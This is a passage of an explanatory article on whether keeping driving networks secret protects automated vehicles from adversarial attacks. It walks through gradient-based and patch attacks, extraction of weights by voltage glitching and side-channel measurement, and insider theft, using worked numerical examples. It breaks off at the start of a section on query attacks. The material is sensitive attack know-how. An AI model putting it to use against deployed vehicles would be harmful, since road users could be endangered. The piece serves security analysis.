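# Closed driving models and white-box attacks: does secrecy protect automated vehicles?

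## What a white-box attack needs, and why closed models seem to prevent it

An automated vehicle does some or all of its own driving, from reading speed-limit signs to carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Much of its software consists of neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, set during training on recorded examples. The most effective known attacks on a neural network start with a copy of it. An attacker who has the weights and the architecture (the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect) can calculate which change to an image will push the network hardest towards a wrong answer. Researchers call this a white-box attack. Many of them consider it unrealistic against a car on the road, because carmakers and their suppliers rarely publish their networks and the attacker would first have to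 obtain a copy.

### The parts of a driving system

Developers mostly built driving software as a chain of separate modules for more than two decades, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors collect raw data. A localisation module locates the car on a map. A perception module finds and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their speeds, a prediction module forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds, and a planning module picks a path. A control module turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

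Two smaller steps, preprocessing and tracking, matter a great deal to an attacker. Preprocessing software crops, rescales or colour-corrects an image before it reaches a perception network. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) simulated a camera that records 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the image encoder of Dolphins, one of the research models they tested, accepts 336 by 336, about 5% as many. After the perception network has run, tracking software links detections from one frame to the next so that the car does not lose track of a pedestrian it misses in a single frame.

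Traffic sign recognition is a small, very common example of such a system, with a camera behind the windscreen, a network that detects signs, and a display on the dashboard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States have it.

The alternative to the chain of modules is end-to-end driving, in which one jointly trained system does most of this work. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single function that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs values for steering, throttle and brake. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as one network that replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Many end-to-end systems still contain structured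 intermediate results, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts them as end-to-end because their training is aimed at the final driving behaviour. The chipmaker NVIDIA says the driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end system with a separate, conventionally engineered safety system that runs in parallel.

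In a modular car, a false sign detection must get through tracking and planning before it affects how the car drives. Developers train an end-to-end network by tracing errors in the steering command back through the network. An attacker with the weights could use the same method to work out how individual pixels affect the steering.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. To make the idea testable, researchers limit how large the alteration may be. In the notation of Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the white-box attacker's problem for one image is

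$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, x′ the altered image and f the network. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. D measures how far the altered image is from the original, and ε is the largest distance allowed. With a common choice of D, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The attack is nearly the reverse of training, in which developers adjust the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. The attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss, leaving the weights fixed.

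A toy sign reader shows the mechanism. Its two inputs are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a score, s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 1, and reports a stop sign whenever s is above zero. A photograph of a stop sign gives x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, so s = 2.4 − 3.0 + 1 = 0.4, and the reader correctly reports a stop sign. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns that score into a probability of 0.60. The loss, 0.51, is the negative logarithm of that probability.

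Next the attacker computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each input increases. In this model it equals −(1 − 0.60) times the weights (4, −6), or about (−1.6, 2.4). The loss therefore rises if the first pixel gets darker and the second gets brighter. The attacker moves each pixel in that direction by the full allowance, ε = 0.1, to reach (0.5, 0.6). The new score is 2.0 − 3.6 + 1 = −0.6, which lowers the probability of a stop sign to 0.35 and doubles the loss to 1.04. The reader no longer reports a stop sign.

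In this calculation, the attacker used the weights only to determine which way to move each pixel. Without them, the attacker has to guess. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 lowers the score only to 0.2, and only one of the four ways to move both pixels by the full amount fools the reader.

Guessing which way to change each input becomes much less effective, compared with knowing, as the number of inputs grows. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels holds 338,688 numbers. In a linear model whose weights are all the same size, changing every number by the same small amount, each in the right direction, moves the score 338,688 times as far as changing one number does. If the directions are random, the score typically moves only about 582 times as far (the square root of 338,688), and half the time it moves toward the correct answer. This is why an alteration too faint for a person to notice can change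 a network's answer, while ordinary camera noise of the same strength usually does not.

Real driving networks are not linear, so the gradient is accurate only close to the current image. The fast gradient sign method takes the single step just shown, while the basic iterative method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Both need the model's gradients, and *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) concludes that a real attacker using them would need complete access to the model.

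### From pixels to printed patches

So far the attacker has been free to set pixel values one at a time. On the road that would mean changing images after they leave the camera, which Marchiori and colleagues treat as realistic only for an attacker who already controls the vehicle's internal network. Most research on cars therefore turns to objects that anyone can put beside a road. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene and may look as strange as it likes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, write the resulting image as

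$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \delta$$

where δ is the pattern, M is a mask with the value 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The limit on how much each pixel may change has gone, and a limit on area has taken its place. Against sign readers, Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign stop the car from detecting it, from appearing attacks, in which a poster produces a detection where no such sign exists.

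A printed patch cannot change as the car approaches. In one of the scenes Fernandez and colleagues simulated, a patch of one square metre hangs in a bus shelter and comes into view at about 30 metres. At 10 metres, where the car has to decide whether to stop for a pedestrian, the patch fills 5 to 7% of the image width, or roughly 96 to 134 pixels. At 30 metres it would fill a third of that. The pattern was designed at 512 by 512 pixels, so most of its fine detail never reaches the camera. Viewing angle, sunlight, shadow and the printer's inks distort it further.

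The standard remedy has the name expectation over transformation. Instead of raising the loss on one image, the attacker raises its average over many randomly varied copies:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, T_k)$$

where θ is the patch and each Tₖ is one random variation of the scene. (An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the distance to that answer instead, averaged in the same way.) Fernandez and colleagues used five copies per step, with shifts of up to 5 pixels, brightness changes of up to 10% and small changes in contrast. Those ranges are narrow. The difference between noon and dusk is far larger than 10%, so a patch that tolerates these variations has passed a fairly gentle test.

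### What a manufacturer can keep secret

"The model" is really several things, and a manufacturer can lose one while keeping the others.

The attack in the toy example depended on the model's weights, because an attacker cannot compute the gradient without them. An attacker who knows the architecture can train a network of the same design, but training starts from random numbers and depends on the data, so the copy will have different weights and somewhat different weak points.

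The architecture is less precise information than the weights, but hiding it still hinders an attacker. A file of weights is hard to use without knowing which layer each number belongs to, and an attacker who wants a stand-in model has to guess which public network resembles the hidden one. Marchiori and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about attacks that transfer between models, call access to the architecture the most critical aspect of defence.

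Preprocessing gets less attention, but a wrong assumption about it can spoil an otherwise correct calculation. If software scales the full camera frame down to 336 pixels across, the bus-shelter patch at 10 metres shrinks to between 17 and 24 pixels. An attacker who assumed a different crop or scale would have tuned details that the scaling averages away.

Training data differs from the other items because a white-box attacker hardly needs it. The weights already contain what the network learned, and the attacker can compute the gradient from them. Keeping the data secret hinders an attacker who has no access to the model and wants to train a substitute. Chen and colleagues list the need for a large training set among the main weaknesses of substitute-based attacks.

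Finally, an attacker needs to know the logic after the network, which decides whether a wrong answer changes anything the car displays or does. Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four commercial car models, and most attempts had no effect. Once these cars had detected a sign, many kept its type and position in memory until they had driven past it, however long that took. Ordinary tracking typically holds a detection for less than three seconds. With the longer memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and, for simplicity, they are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment then hides the sign for the whole approach in only 35% of cases, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in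 65%. An attacker who knew the network perfectly but didn't know about this memory would badly misjudge both attacks' chances of success.

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge map onto these secrets roughly as follows.

| What the attacker knows | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | yes | usually | no |
| Weights | yes | usually not | no |
| Preprocessing | normally assumed | sometimes | no |
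| Training data | not needed to compute the attack | sometimes | no |
| Logic after the network | only with access to the whole system | in part | only what the car's behaviour reveals |

Studies of black-box attacks differ in what they allow the attacker to do. Fernandez and colleagues let the attacker submit images to the model and read its answers. Sahu and colleagues do not allow this, so their attacker has only substitute models and ready-made distortions. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the attacker can observe the target's answers but designs patches offline on openly available models before putting them on billboards.

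Authors use "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently, which makes claims about realism hard to compare. The US standards institute NIST (2025) includes training data in white-box knowledge, so an attacker who has the model and its weights but not the data counts as grey-box. Carlini and colleagues would call the same attacker white-box. *Beyond Crash* (2026), which describes an attack from a screen mounted on the back of the car in front, uses "graybox" for an adversary who may have the victim's architecture and weights but lacks its live output and planned route. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) grades knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the whole vehicle system, which offers a way to resolve the inconsistency.

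The grey-box label can also make an attack sound easier than it is. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes grey-box attackers as people who may know the type of network but don't know its weights. Its formal threat model nevertheless gives the attacker gradients from the target's Transformer backbone, the large component that extracts features from the image. Computing those gradients ordinarily requires the backbone's weights, so the attack is effectively white-box for that component. The paper separately reports that the altered images also work on models other than the one used to make them, and attacking a model that way requires much less of the attacker.

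### Who calls white-box attacks unrealistic, and what they infer from it

Two claims appear in this literature and are easy to confuse. The first, a description, is that white-box attacks on deployed cars are unrealistic because attackers cannot get the model. The second, a judgement, is that the model's secrecy may therefore count as a defence.

Many researchers accept this description. Chen and colleagues argued in 2023 that white-box patch attacks are less practical because most real applications, including self-driving cars, do not release their models. Wang and colleagues make the argument most carefully. They assume an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the weights of a commercial sign reader, since these products are closed-source by default and "there is no effective approach to generally reverse-engineer them". The argument is blunter in papers from 2026. Sahu and colleagues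 complain that earlier studies of end-to-end driving "often assume unrealistic white-box access". Zeng and colleagues call the requirement of full transparency impractical for real-world deployments. Fernandez and colleagues justify their black-box attacker by saying that production systems typically protect their internal architecture.

There is some indirect evidence that the secrecy is real. Guan and colleagues, surveying end-to-end driving, had to leave out purely proprietary systems because too little detail had been published to compare them. But an attacker who owns the car is not limited to publications. The statements about realism are premises used to define a threat model or motivate a new kind of attack, and they do not rest on failed attempts to extract a network from a vehicle. The word "generally" in Wang and colleagues' sentence also matters, because an attacker interested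 in one popular car needs a method that works on that car, not on every brand.

Even people who consider white-box attacks impractical have reasons to keep studying them. *UniAda* (2026), one of the attacks that Zeng and colleagues class as impractical, presents full access as the gravest threat to a network but describes white-box methods as useful mainly for verifying software. NIST similarly says that researchers analyse these attacks chiefly to test a system against the worst case. A manufacturer has its own model's weights, so it can run that test even if no outsider can. Carlini and colleagues likewise distinguish measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision from stopping a particular adversary who has no direct access to the model.

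*Crash Course* argues that secrecy protects the car. Marchiori and colleagues describe the architecture as proprietary and closely guarded, and conclude that closed architectures mitigate several adversarial threats at every level of automation. For cars that drive themselves within set limits, they consider it imperative that attackers cannot reach the model's parameters. They call restricting access "the best solution until effective defenses" against such attacks exist. They concede that this is security by obscurity, which relies on a design staying secret and conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even when its design is known.

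The description alone does not establish their conclusion, which also requires that the model stay secret for as long as the cars are in use and that attackers without the model be much weaker than attackers with it. *Crash Course* itself gives a reason to doubt the second requirement. It plays down attacks computed on substitute models by citing a finding that simple manipulations of the input, made without any gradient, often work better. If that finding is right, it counts against substitute models but does little to support secrecy, because attackers can make such manipulations without access to the model.

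## Getting the model out of the car

A car can't depend on a phone signal to steer or brake, so its driving network runs on a computer inside the car. Whoever buys the car also gets a protected copy of the network's architecture and weights. To use that copy in a white-box attack, the owner has to get past the computer's security and then turn the recovered files back into a network that works outside the car. An attacker can also get the model without opening the protected files, by measuring the chip's physical emissions while it runs the network or by taking the model from inside the company that built it.

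### How a car's computer protects its model

Signed boot controls which programs a computer can run. *Glitching AP4* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues) traces the process on the fourth generation of Tesla's Autopilot computer, which appeared in 2023. Tesla signs its programs with a private key, and the chip holds a short fingerprint of Tesla's top-level certificate. At start-up, a small permanent program compares the certificate with that fingerprint, then uses the certificate to verify the signature on the next program. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If an owner swaps in a home-made program at any step, the signature check fails and the computer doesn't run it. Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment, describes a similar arrangement on the previous generation, where a security system inside Tesla's own chip verifies all the software loaded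 after it.

A signature stops the computer from running unauthorized programs, but anyone can still read a signed file. Tesla therefore encrypts the storage in its later Autopilot computers, which it had left unencrypted in early ones, with a key held inside the main chip. An owner who removes the storage chip and reads it on another machine gets scrambled data.

Some keys are stored in slots in the chip's cryptographic engine. Software can have the engine encrypt or decrypt data with these keys but can't read them, so even someone who controls the software can't copy them.

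The weights are also encrypted when the car downloads them from Tesla's servers. A separate safety processor decrypts the key that unlocks them, and the decrypted weights stay in protected memory that belongs to the neural-network processor. With this design, even someone with root access (full administrative control of the main operating system) wouldn't see the weights.

### Why possession of the car matters

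All of these protections have to work on a machine in the attacker's hands. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies which run models on cameras, drones and vehicles put valuable weights under the physical control of people they may have no reason to trust. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how many queries a customer makes and close the account of anyone who behaves suspiciously. A car's owner can take out its computer and work on it unsupervised for months, replacing ruined boards with others from a scrapyard. In any ordinary design, the chip must also hold the weights unencrypted at some point, because it cannot multiply by encrypted numbers.

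Owners who have no interest in adversarial examples may still want to break into their cars to get paid features for free. In 2023 members of the Berlin team broke into Tesla's infotainment computer, which runs the central screen. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reported that the method needed physical access to the car and might switch on features that Tesla sells separately, though the researchers said this would take more work. People who want free features will pay for break-in tools, and the same tools may help somebody who wants the model.

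One such tool is voltage fault injection, or glitching. A processor computes reliably only within a certain range of supply voltage, and a very short dip can make it skip an instruction or read a wrong value. If the dip happens while the start-up program is checking a signature, the program may continue as if the signature were valid. Most attempts have no effect or crash the computer, but the attacker can restart it and try again.

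### Two break-ins at TU Berlin

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, attacked the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip found in Tesla's Autopilot and in a Mercedes-Benz infotainment system. Tesla used this generation of chip in the Autopilot computers of 2016 and 2017 and moved to its own design in 2019. The attack required physical access to the chip and control over its power supply. The researchers found a hidden start-up program that Nvidia uses for testing and disables with one-time electronic fuses before the chips ship. They re-enabled it with a voltage fault, which let them run their own code with the highest privileges.

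Bittner and colleagues recovered the firmware of that start-up program and the decryption keys for later stages of the boot process. The keys matter because they decrypt the stages at which a car's own software loads. The study concerned the security of the chip, however, and did not recover a driving network. Bittner and colleagues also warn that a small device soldered into the computer could use the hidden program to bypass the signature checks during normal operation. The technique is well known. They date the threat to the early 2000s and complain that manufacturers still seem to forget the countermeasures.

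In 2023 Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob of TU Berlin gained root access to the third-generation Autopilot computer, which uses Tesla's own chip. They presented the work at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They too used a voltage fault, on a board that had come out of a scrapped car. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode* put the cost of the tools at a few hundred euros and said the team bought the board from a local scrap dealer. Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*, relying on an interview in Der Spiegel, gave a figure of about 600 euros and said that software alone would not have been enough. (Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, had obtained root access to an earlier Autopilot computer, and the next section covers what it did with it.)

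According to the talk's abstract, the attack let the team extract arbitrary code, user data and several cryptographic keys. One key is unique to each computer and proves the computer's identity to Tesla's servers. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* adds that the team recovered a video with location data that a previous owner had deleted. The abstract mentions Tesla's machine-learning models as something the platform's security is meant to protect, but it doesn't report that the team recovered a driving network or ran one outside the car.

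The team's later work on the fourth-generation computer came closer. Kühnapfel and colleagues report that largely the same attack worked and that they met no new countermeasures, although they had to remove more components from the board. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one every six seconds at 33 attempts a second. They list the key that encrypts the weights among the things an attacker can extract, though the chip's deepest keys appeared to be safe. Anyone with the weight key and the matching encrypted file could in principle decrypt the weights on another computer. The team doesn't show this in its slides, but describes the attack as a threat to Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", and as a way for outsiders to study adversarial attacks on the system.

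Tesla may yet close this route, and Kühnapfel and colleagues warn that the opportunity for outside analysis is running out. But a software update cannot rewrite a chip's permanent start-up program, so a weakness there can last as long as the car does. Much the same attack worked on two generations of hardware four years apart.

### From a stolen file to a white-box attack

Suppose an attacker has the decrypted file, which contains a long run of numbers. A white-box attack requires a network through which the attacker can compute gradients, and building one from the file takes several steps.

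The first is to decode the format. Before shipping a trained network, manufacturers normally pass it through a compiler, which rearranges it to run fast on one particular chip. TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler, times several implementations of each layer and keeps the fastest, so the same network can be arranged differently on different hardware. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, had to work out what TensorRT had produced before they could attack it, even though they had supplied the networks themselves. Since the source code was not available, they translated the compiled program into readable machine instructions and studied those. They found that the chip packs two 16-bit numbers or four 8-bit numbers into each 32-bit register and fills unused places with zeros. A colour image has three channels, so at the first layer one place in four may be padding. An attacker who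 reads the numbers in the wrong order, or mistakes the padding for weights, gets a network that produces nonsense.

The values of the weights have usually changed too. Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number and a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, a trained weight of 0.437 becomes 44, which stands for 0.44. Another group of weights in the same network might have a scale of 0.002, where 44 would stand for 0.088. The attacker must therefore find every scale and match it to the right weights. Some hardware requires quantisation. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain in *No TPU Left Behind* that Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator chip, accepts only compiled models that have 8-bit weights and use operations the chip supports.

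Rounding also makes the output change in steps. Between steps the slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. The usual solution is to rebuild the layers with ordinary decimal numbers, using 0.44 in place of 44, and to ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction.

An attacker also needs to know how the images are preprocessed. The stolen file may not show this, because the cropping, scaling and colour correction may happen in a different program from the one that runs the network, or in the camera's own electronics. The bus-shelter patch in the previous section showed what a wrong guess about scale can do. If the car has several cameras, the attacker would also need to know which image goes to which input. Tesla's computers of 2016 to 2019 took images from eight cameras.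 The attacker would also need to know whether the network receives earlier frames.

Finally, the attacker checks the copy. With control of the original computer, they can feed the same recorded images to both networks and compare the outputs. Small differences come from rounding, while large ones usually come from a wrong scale, a swapped colour channel or a missing step. Comparing the networks layer by layer shows where the error begins.

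An imperfect copy of the network may be enough for an attacker. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, recovered networks matched the original's accuracy even though many individual weights were wrong, and the researchers could use these copies to make adversarial examples. It is not publicly known how long recovering a production driving network would take, because the TU Berlin team's account ends once they have the keys.

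### How updates age a stolen copy

A stolen network goes out of date when the manufacturer retrains it and sends out new weights. The attacker's gradients then come from a model that the car no longer runs, so the attack becomes a transfer attack between closely related models, which a later section covers.

The toy sign reader from the previous section shows why an old copy can stay useful. Its score was s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 1, and the attacker fooled it by moving the pixels from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6). Suppose an update changes the formula to 5x₁ − 5x₂ + 0.3. The original sign's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so the new reader recognises it more confidently. But the altered image scores 2.5 − 3.0 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the old attack still works. It works because raising x₁ still raises the score and raising x₂ still lowers it. In a network with millions of weights, retraining will change some of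 these directions and leave others alone. How much the attack weakens depends on how much the network has changed, and starting again with a new architecture would weaken it more than adjusting the existing weights.

Other parts of the stolen material go out of date more slowly. A manufacturer has little reason to change the file format, the layout of the compiled layers or the preprocessing every time it retrains, so an attacker who can still get into the computer should need much less work to extract the second copy than the first. An attacker with a single leaked file and no car has only that version of the model. If an update defeats a poster already hanging by the road, somebody would have to replace the poster.

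### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

Side-channel extraction recovers a model from a chip's physical signals, without breaking the computer's software. The current a chip draws varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, and the changing current produces a weak electromagnetic field. Since the 1990s researchers have used such signals to recover secret keys from smartcards. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't prevent the attack, because the chip decrypts them before it multiplies. Kurian and colleagues cite one such attack on a commercial accelerator that keeps the network encrypted.

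The attacker first places a probe near the chip or its power-supply components and uses an oscilloscope to record the signal while the network processes one input. This recording is called a trace. On one of the boards that Horvath and colleagues attacked, the trace of the first layer alone had 400,000 samples.

The trace then reveals the architecture, because different operations take different times and leave different patterns. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) measured four common activation functions, the simple formulas that a network applies after each weighted sum. On a small 8-bit processor, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. Tanh and sigmoid can still be told apart because their times vary differently with the input. The researchers could also count the neurons in a layer by eye, since each left a burst of multiplications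 followed by an activation. The structure is fairly exposed on larger processors too. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a $3 sensor to read the structure of networks from the magnetic field around a graphics processor's power cable.

Weights are much harder, and the attacker has to guess them one at a time. A chip can't compute a long weighted sum all at once. It builds the sum up in steps:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

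Here xⱼ is a known input, wⱼ the unknown weight and sⱼ the running total. For each possible value of wⱼ, the attacker calculates the resulting total and predicts the signal it should produce. Attackers commonly assume that the signal rises with the number of ones in the total's binary form. The attacker repeats this for many inputs and keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces. The attacker then uses that weight to calculate the starting total for guessing the next one.

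Suppose the secret weight is 3, the running total is zero, and the inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 6, 15 and 21, which in binary contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. If the measured signal follows those counts exactly, the guess 3 has a correlation of 1. The guess 4 predicts 1, 1, 2 and 3 ones and reaches 0.64, while the guess 5 predicts 2, 2, 3 and 3 and reaches 0.90. A little noise could easily hide the gap between 0.90 and 1, which is why real attacks need so many traces. The guess 6 also has a correlation of 1, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits and leaves the number of ones unchanged. No number of traces can separate 3 from 6 in this example, but later steps, where the total is no longer zero, may do so.

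### What these attacks have recovered

Batina and colleagues recovered the activation functions, layer sizes and weights of small networks on two microcontrollers, the simple processors in household appliances and other devices. The networks had up to three hidden layers of five or six neurons each, and on the simpler chip the researchers needed about 1,000 traces to find a weight to roughly two decimal places. In larger tests, published in 2019, they copied a network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons that read handwritten digits. The original was right 98.16% of the time and the copy 98.15%. They also copied a network that recognised objects in tiny photographs using three convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across an image. The original scored 78.47% and the copy 78.11%. The copies were complete and worked, but the networks were far simpler than one that drives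 a car, and the chips did their calculations more or less one after another.

BarraCUDA moved the attack to graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and so produce a far noisier signal. Horvath and colleagues tested it on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, using a well-known image network called EfficientNet-B0. On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers with up to 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took ten days and aligning them another day or two, and each weight then needed about six minutes of computation. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they extracted 316 parameters from one layer with up to 3 million traces.

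The standard version of EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so the larger extraction recovered around 0.2% of the network. At six minutes per weight, a single computer would need more than eleven years to recover a million weights. The work divides easily among many machines, and the researchers consider full extraction beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. On the Orin Nano, the deeper layers were harder to extract because each step of the sum combines four 8-bit weights. The attacker has to guess all four together, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities, compared with 256 for a single weight. Choosing inputs that set three of the four terms to zero would avoid this, but the researchers had not shown that it works deep inside a network.

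Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the device. A carmaker that sells its cars can't follow that advice.

In March 2026, an overlapping team improved the method in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). They attacked Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the multiplication in modern Nvidia chips, again on a Jetson Orin Nano and with a network of two layers. They modelled the combined energy use of a group of parallel calculations and pooled evidence from the many sums that use each weight. In a separate, exploratory test, they detected signals through glass, from 100 cm away, from a desktop graphics card running a language model. This weakens the assumption that the attacker has to open the device, although detecting a signal is far from recovering a network.

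Later descriptions can overstate the early results. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) list autonomous vehicles among the devices exposed to such attacks and credit BarraCUDA with reconstructing parameters "with high accuracy", but they don't say what share of the network's parameters it recovered.

Two papers from late 2026 give a clearer idea of the limits. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that recovered a single weight to its full 32-bit precision, from a network of only 67 weights running on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The attack found the exact value in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in every trial with 263 or more. The researchers had first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn how the device behaves, using the same physical board they later attacked. The target was also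 the easiest weight in the network to recover, because the chip uses it first and the attacker chooses the number it multiplies.

In November Qaiss and colleagues, who include several of the BarraCUDA researchers, reported that to their knowledge no attack had yet recovered every layer of a realistic, trained model from an edge device (one that runs the model locally, as a car does). To see how well the standard method would work with perfect measurements, they simulated traces without noise. With such traces, an attacker needs fewer than ten to recover a key of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, but 150,000 did not recover every weight exactly in an image network with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

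Approximate copies were easier to obtain, but the difficulty grew quickly with the number of layers. The eight-layer network needed 5,000 traces for a copy as accurate as the original, and an eleven-layer network needed 20,000. For ResNet-18, a standard network with 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation cost more than $5,000. The number of weights mattered much less, since the eleven-layer network and ResNet-18 are almost the same size, at 9.7 and 11 million weights.

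Qaiss and colleagues give two main reasons. First, computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so adding a small product to a large running total often gives the same result for two neighbouring values of the weight. Second, a trained network discards information at successive layers because it is meant to reduce a varied set of images to a few answers. The numbers deep in the network therefore vary less from one image to the next, which leaves the attacker less to correlate. Researchers had partly missed this problem in earlier experiments because they attacked networks with random weights, which behave differently.

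The researchers then added noise at a level they estimated from the BarraCUDA experiments. The simulated attack recovered 86% of the first layer, in line with the earlier results, when the network had random weights and the attack was given the correct earlier weights at every step. On a trained network without that help, it recovered 34% of the first layer and under 2% of the second.

| Study | Device | Network | Weights recovered | Traces |
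|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | 8-bit microcontroller | up to three hidden layers of 5 or 6 neurons | all, to about two decimal places | about 1,000 |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | EfficientNet-B0, random weights | 9,564 parameters in two layers | up to 20 million |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNet-B0, random weights | 316 parameters in one layer | up to 3 million |
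| Fillo and colleagues | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | 67 weights | one, exactly, in 99% of trials | 171, after 50,000 for preparation |
| Qaiss and colleagues | simulation with realistic noise | EfficientNet-B0, trained | 34% of the first layer, under 2% of the second | 12.24 million |

The November result covers one family of methods and one number format, 16-bit decimals. Qaiss and colleagues say that quantised networks, which use whole numbers, might be easier to attack, but they leave the question open. It matters for cars because these networks are common on small accelerators.

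A partial copy could also help an attacker. In noise-free simulations, Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. This took less training data than training from scratch, and adversarial examples made with the retrained model fooled the original more often than those made with an ordinary surrogate model. With realistic noise, however, the extraction attack failed at the first layer, so for now this advantage has been shown only in simulation.

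Manufacturers can make the measurements harder still. Shielding weakens the signal, and shuffling the order of the multiplications blurs it but slows the computation somewhat. Kurian and colleagues train several versions of each layer and select one at random on every run. Ten layers with three versions each give 59,049 possible networks, all about equally accurate. On the Edge TPU, this pushed the signal below the usual detection threshold for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than 1%. But the model's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions, which is a serious problem for a computer that has to process video in real time.

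On present evidence, attacking the start-up sequence is a much easier way to get a car's weights than recovering them from measurements. The start-up attack has yielded the key to the weights with a few hundred euros' worth of tools, while measurement has taken millions of traces to recover a small part of a network on a development board. A later section explains how this difference affects the way a manufacturer should score the risk of extraction.

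### Theft by insiders

An engineer who works on a driving network may not have to bypass any security to obtain the model. The company's own copy is in the format used for training, and either it is unencrypted or the engineer has access to the key. It is kept with the preprocessing code and documentation that an outsider would have to reconstruct.

Courts have dealt with several thefts from companies that develop driving systems. In November 2023 a German subsidiary of the French car-parts supplier Valeo sued Nvidia in a federal court in California. According to Valeo's complaint, one of its engineers copied source code and internal documents for its parking and driving assistance software before joining Nvidia in 2021. Valeo says it found out in March 2022, when the engineer shared a screen showing Valeo's code during a video call between the two companies. A German court convicted the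 engineer over the theft. Nvidia has said it had no interest in Valeo's code.

US prosecutors have also charged three former employees of Apple's car project. One pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets, in a case centred on a circuit board design. Prosecutors charged another in 2019 with taking manuals and schematics. In an indictment made public in 2023, they accused the third of taking source code for the project's self-driving software.

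These cases mainly concern code, documents and hardware designs, not trained weights. That is weak evidence that weights are not taken, since court records cover only people who were caught, and weights are as easy to copy as code. Stolen source code is useful to an attacker even without the weights, because it can reveal the architecture, the preprocessing and the logic applied to the network's output, which is enough to plan a grey-box attack.

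## Attacking the car by trial and error

An attacker without a copy of the network can still experiment on the original. In a query attack, the attacker gives the target an altered image, notes how the output changes and uses the result to choose the next alteration. This testing replaces the calculation a white-box attacker would use to decide how to change each pixel. Against a car, success depends mostly on how long each trial takes and how much the attacker can learn from it.

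### Measuring the gradient, or searching without it

The most direct method moves one input up and then down by a small amount, h, and compares the losses:

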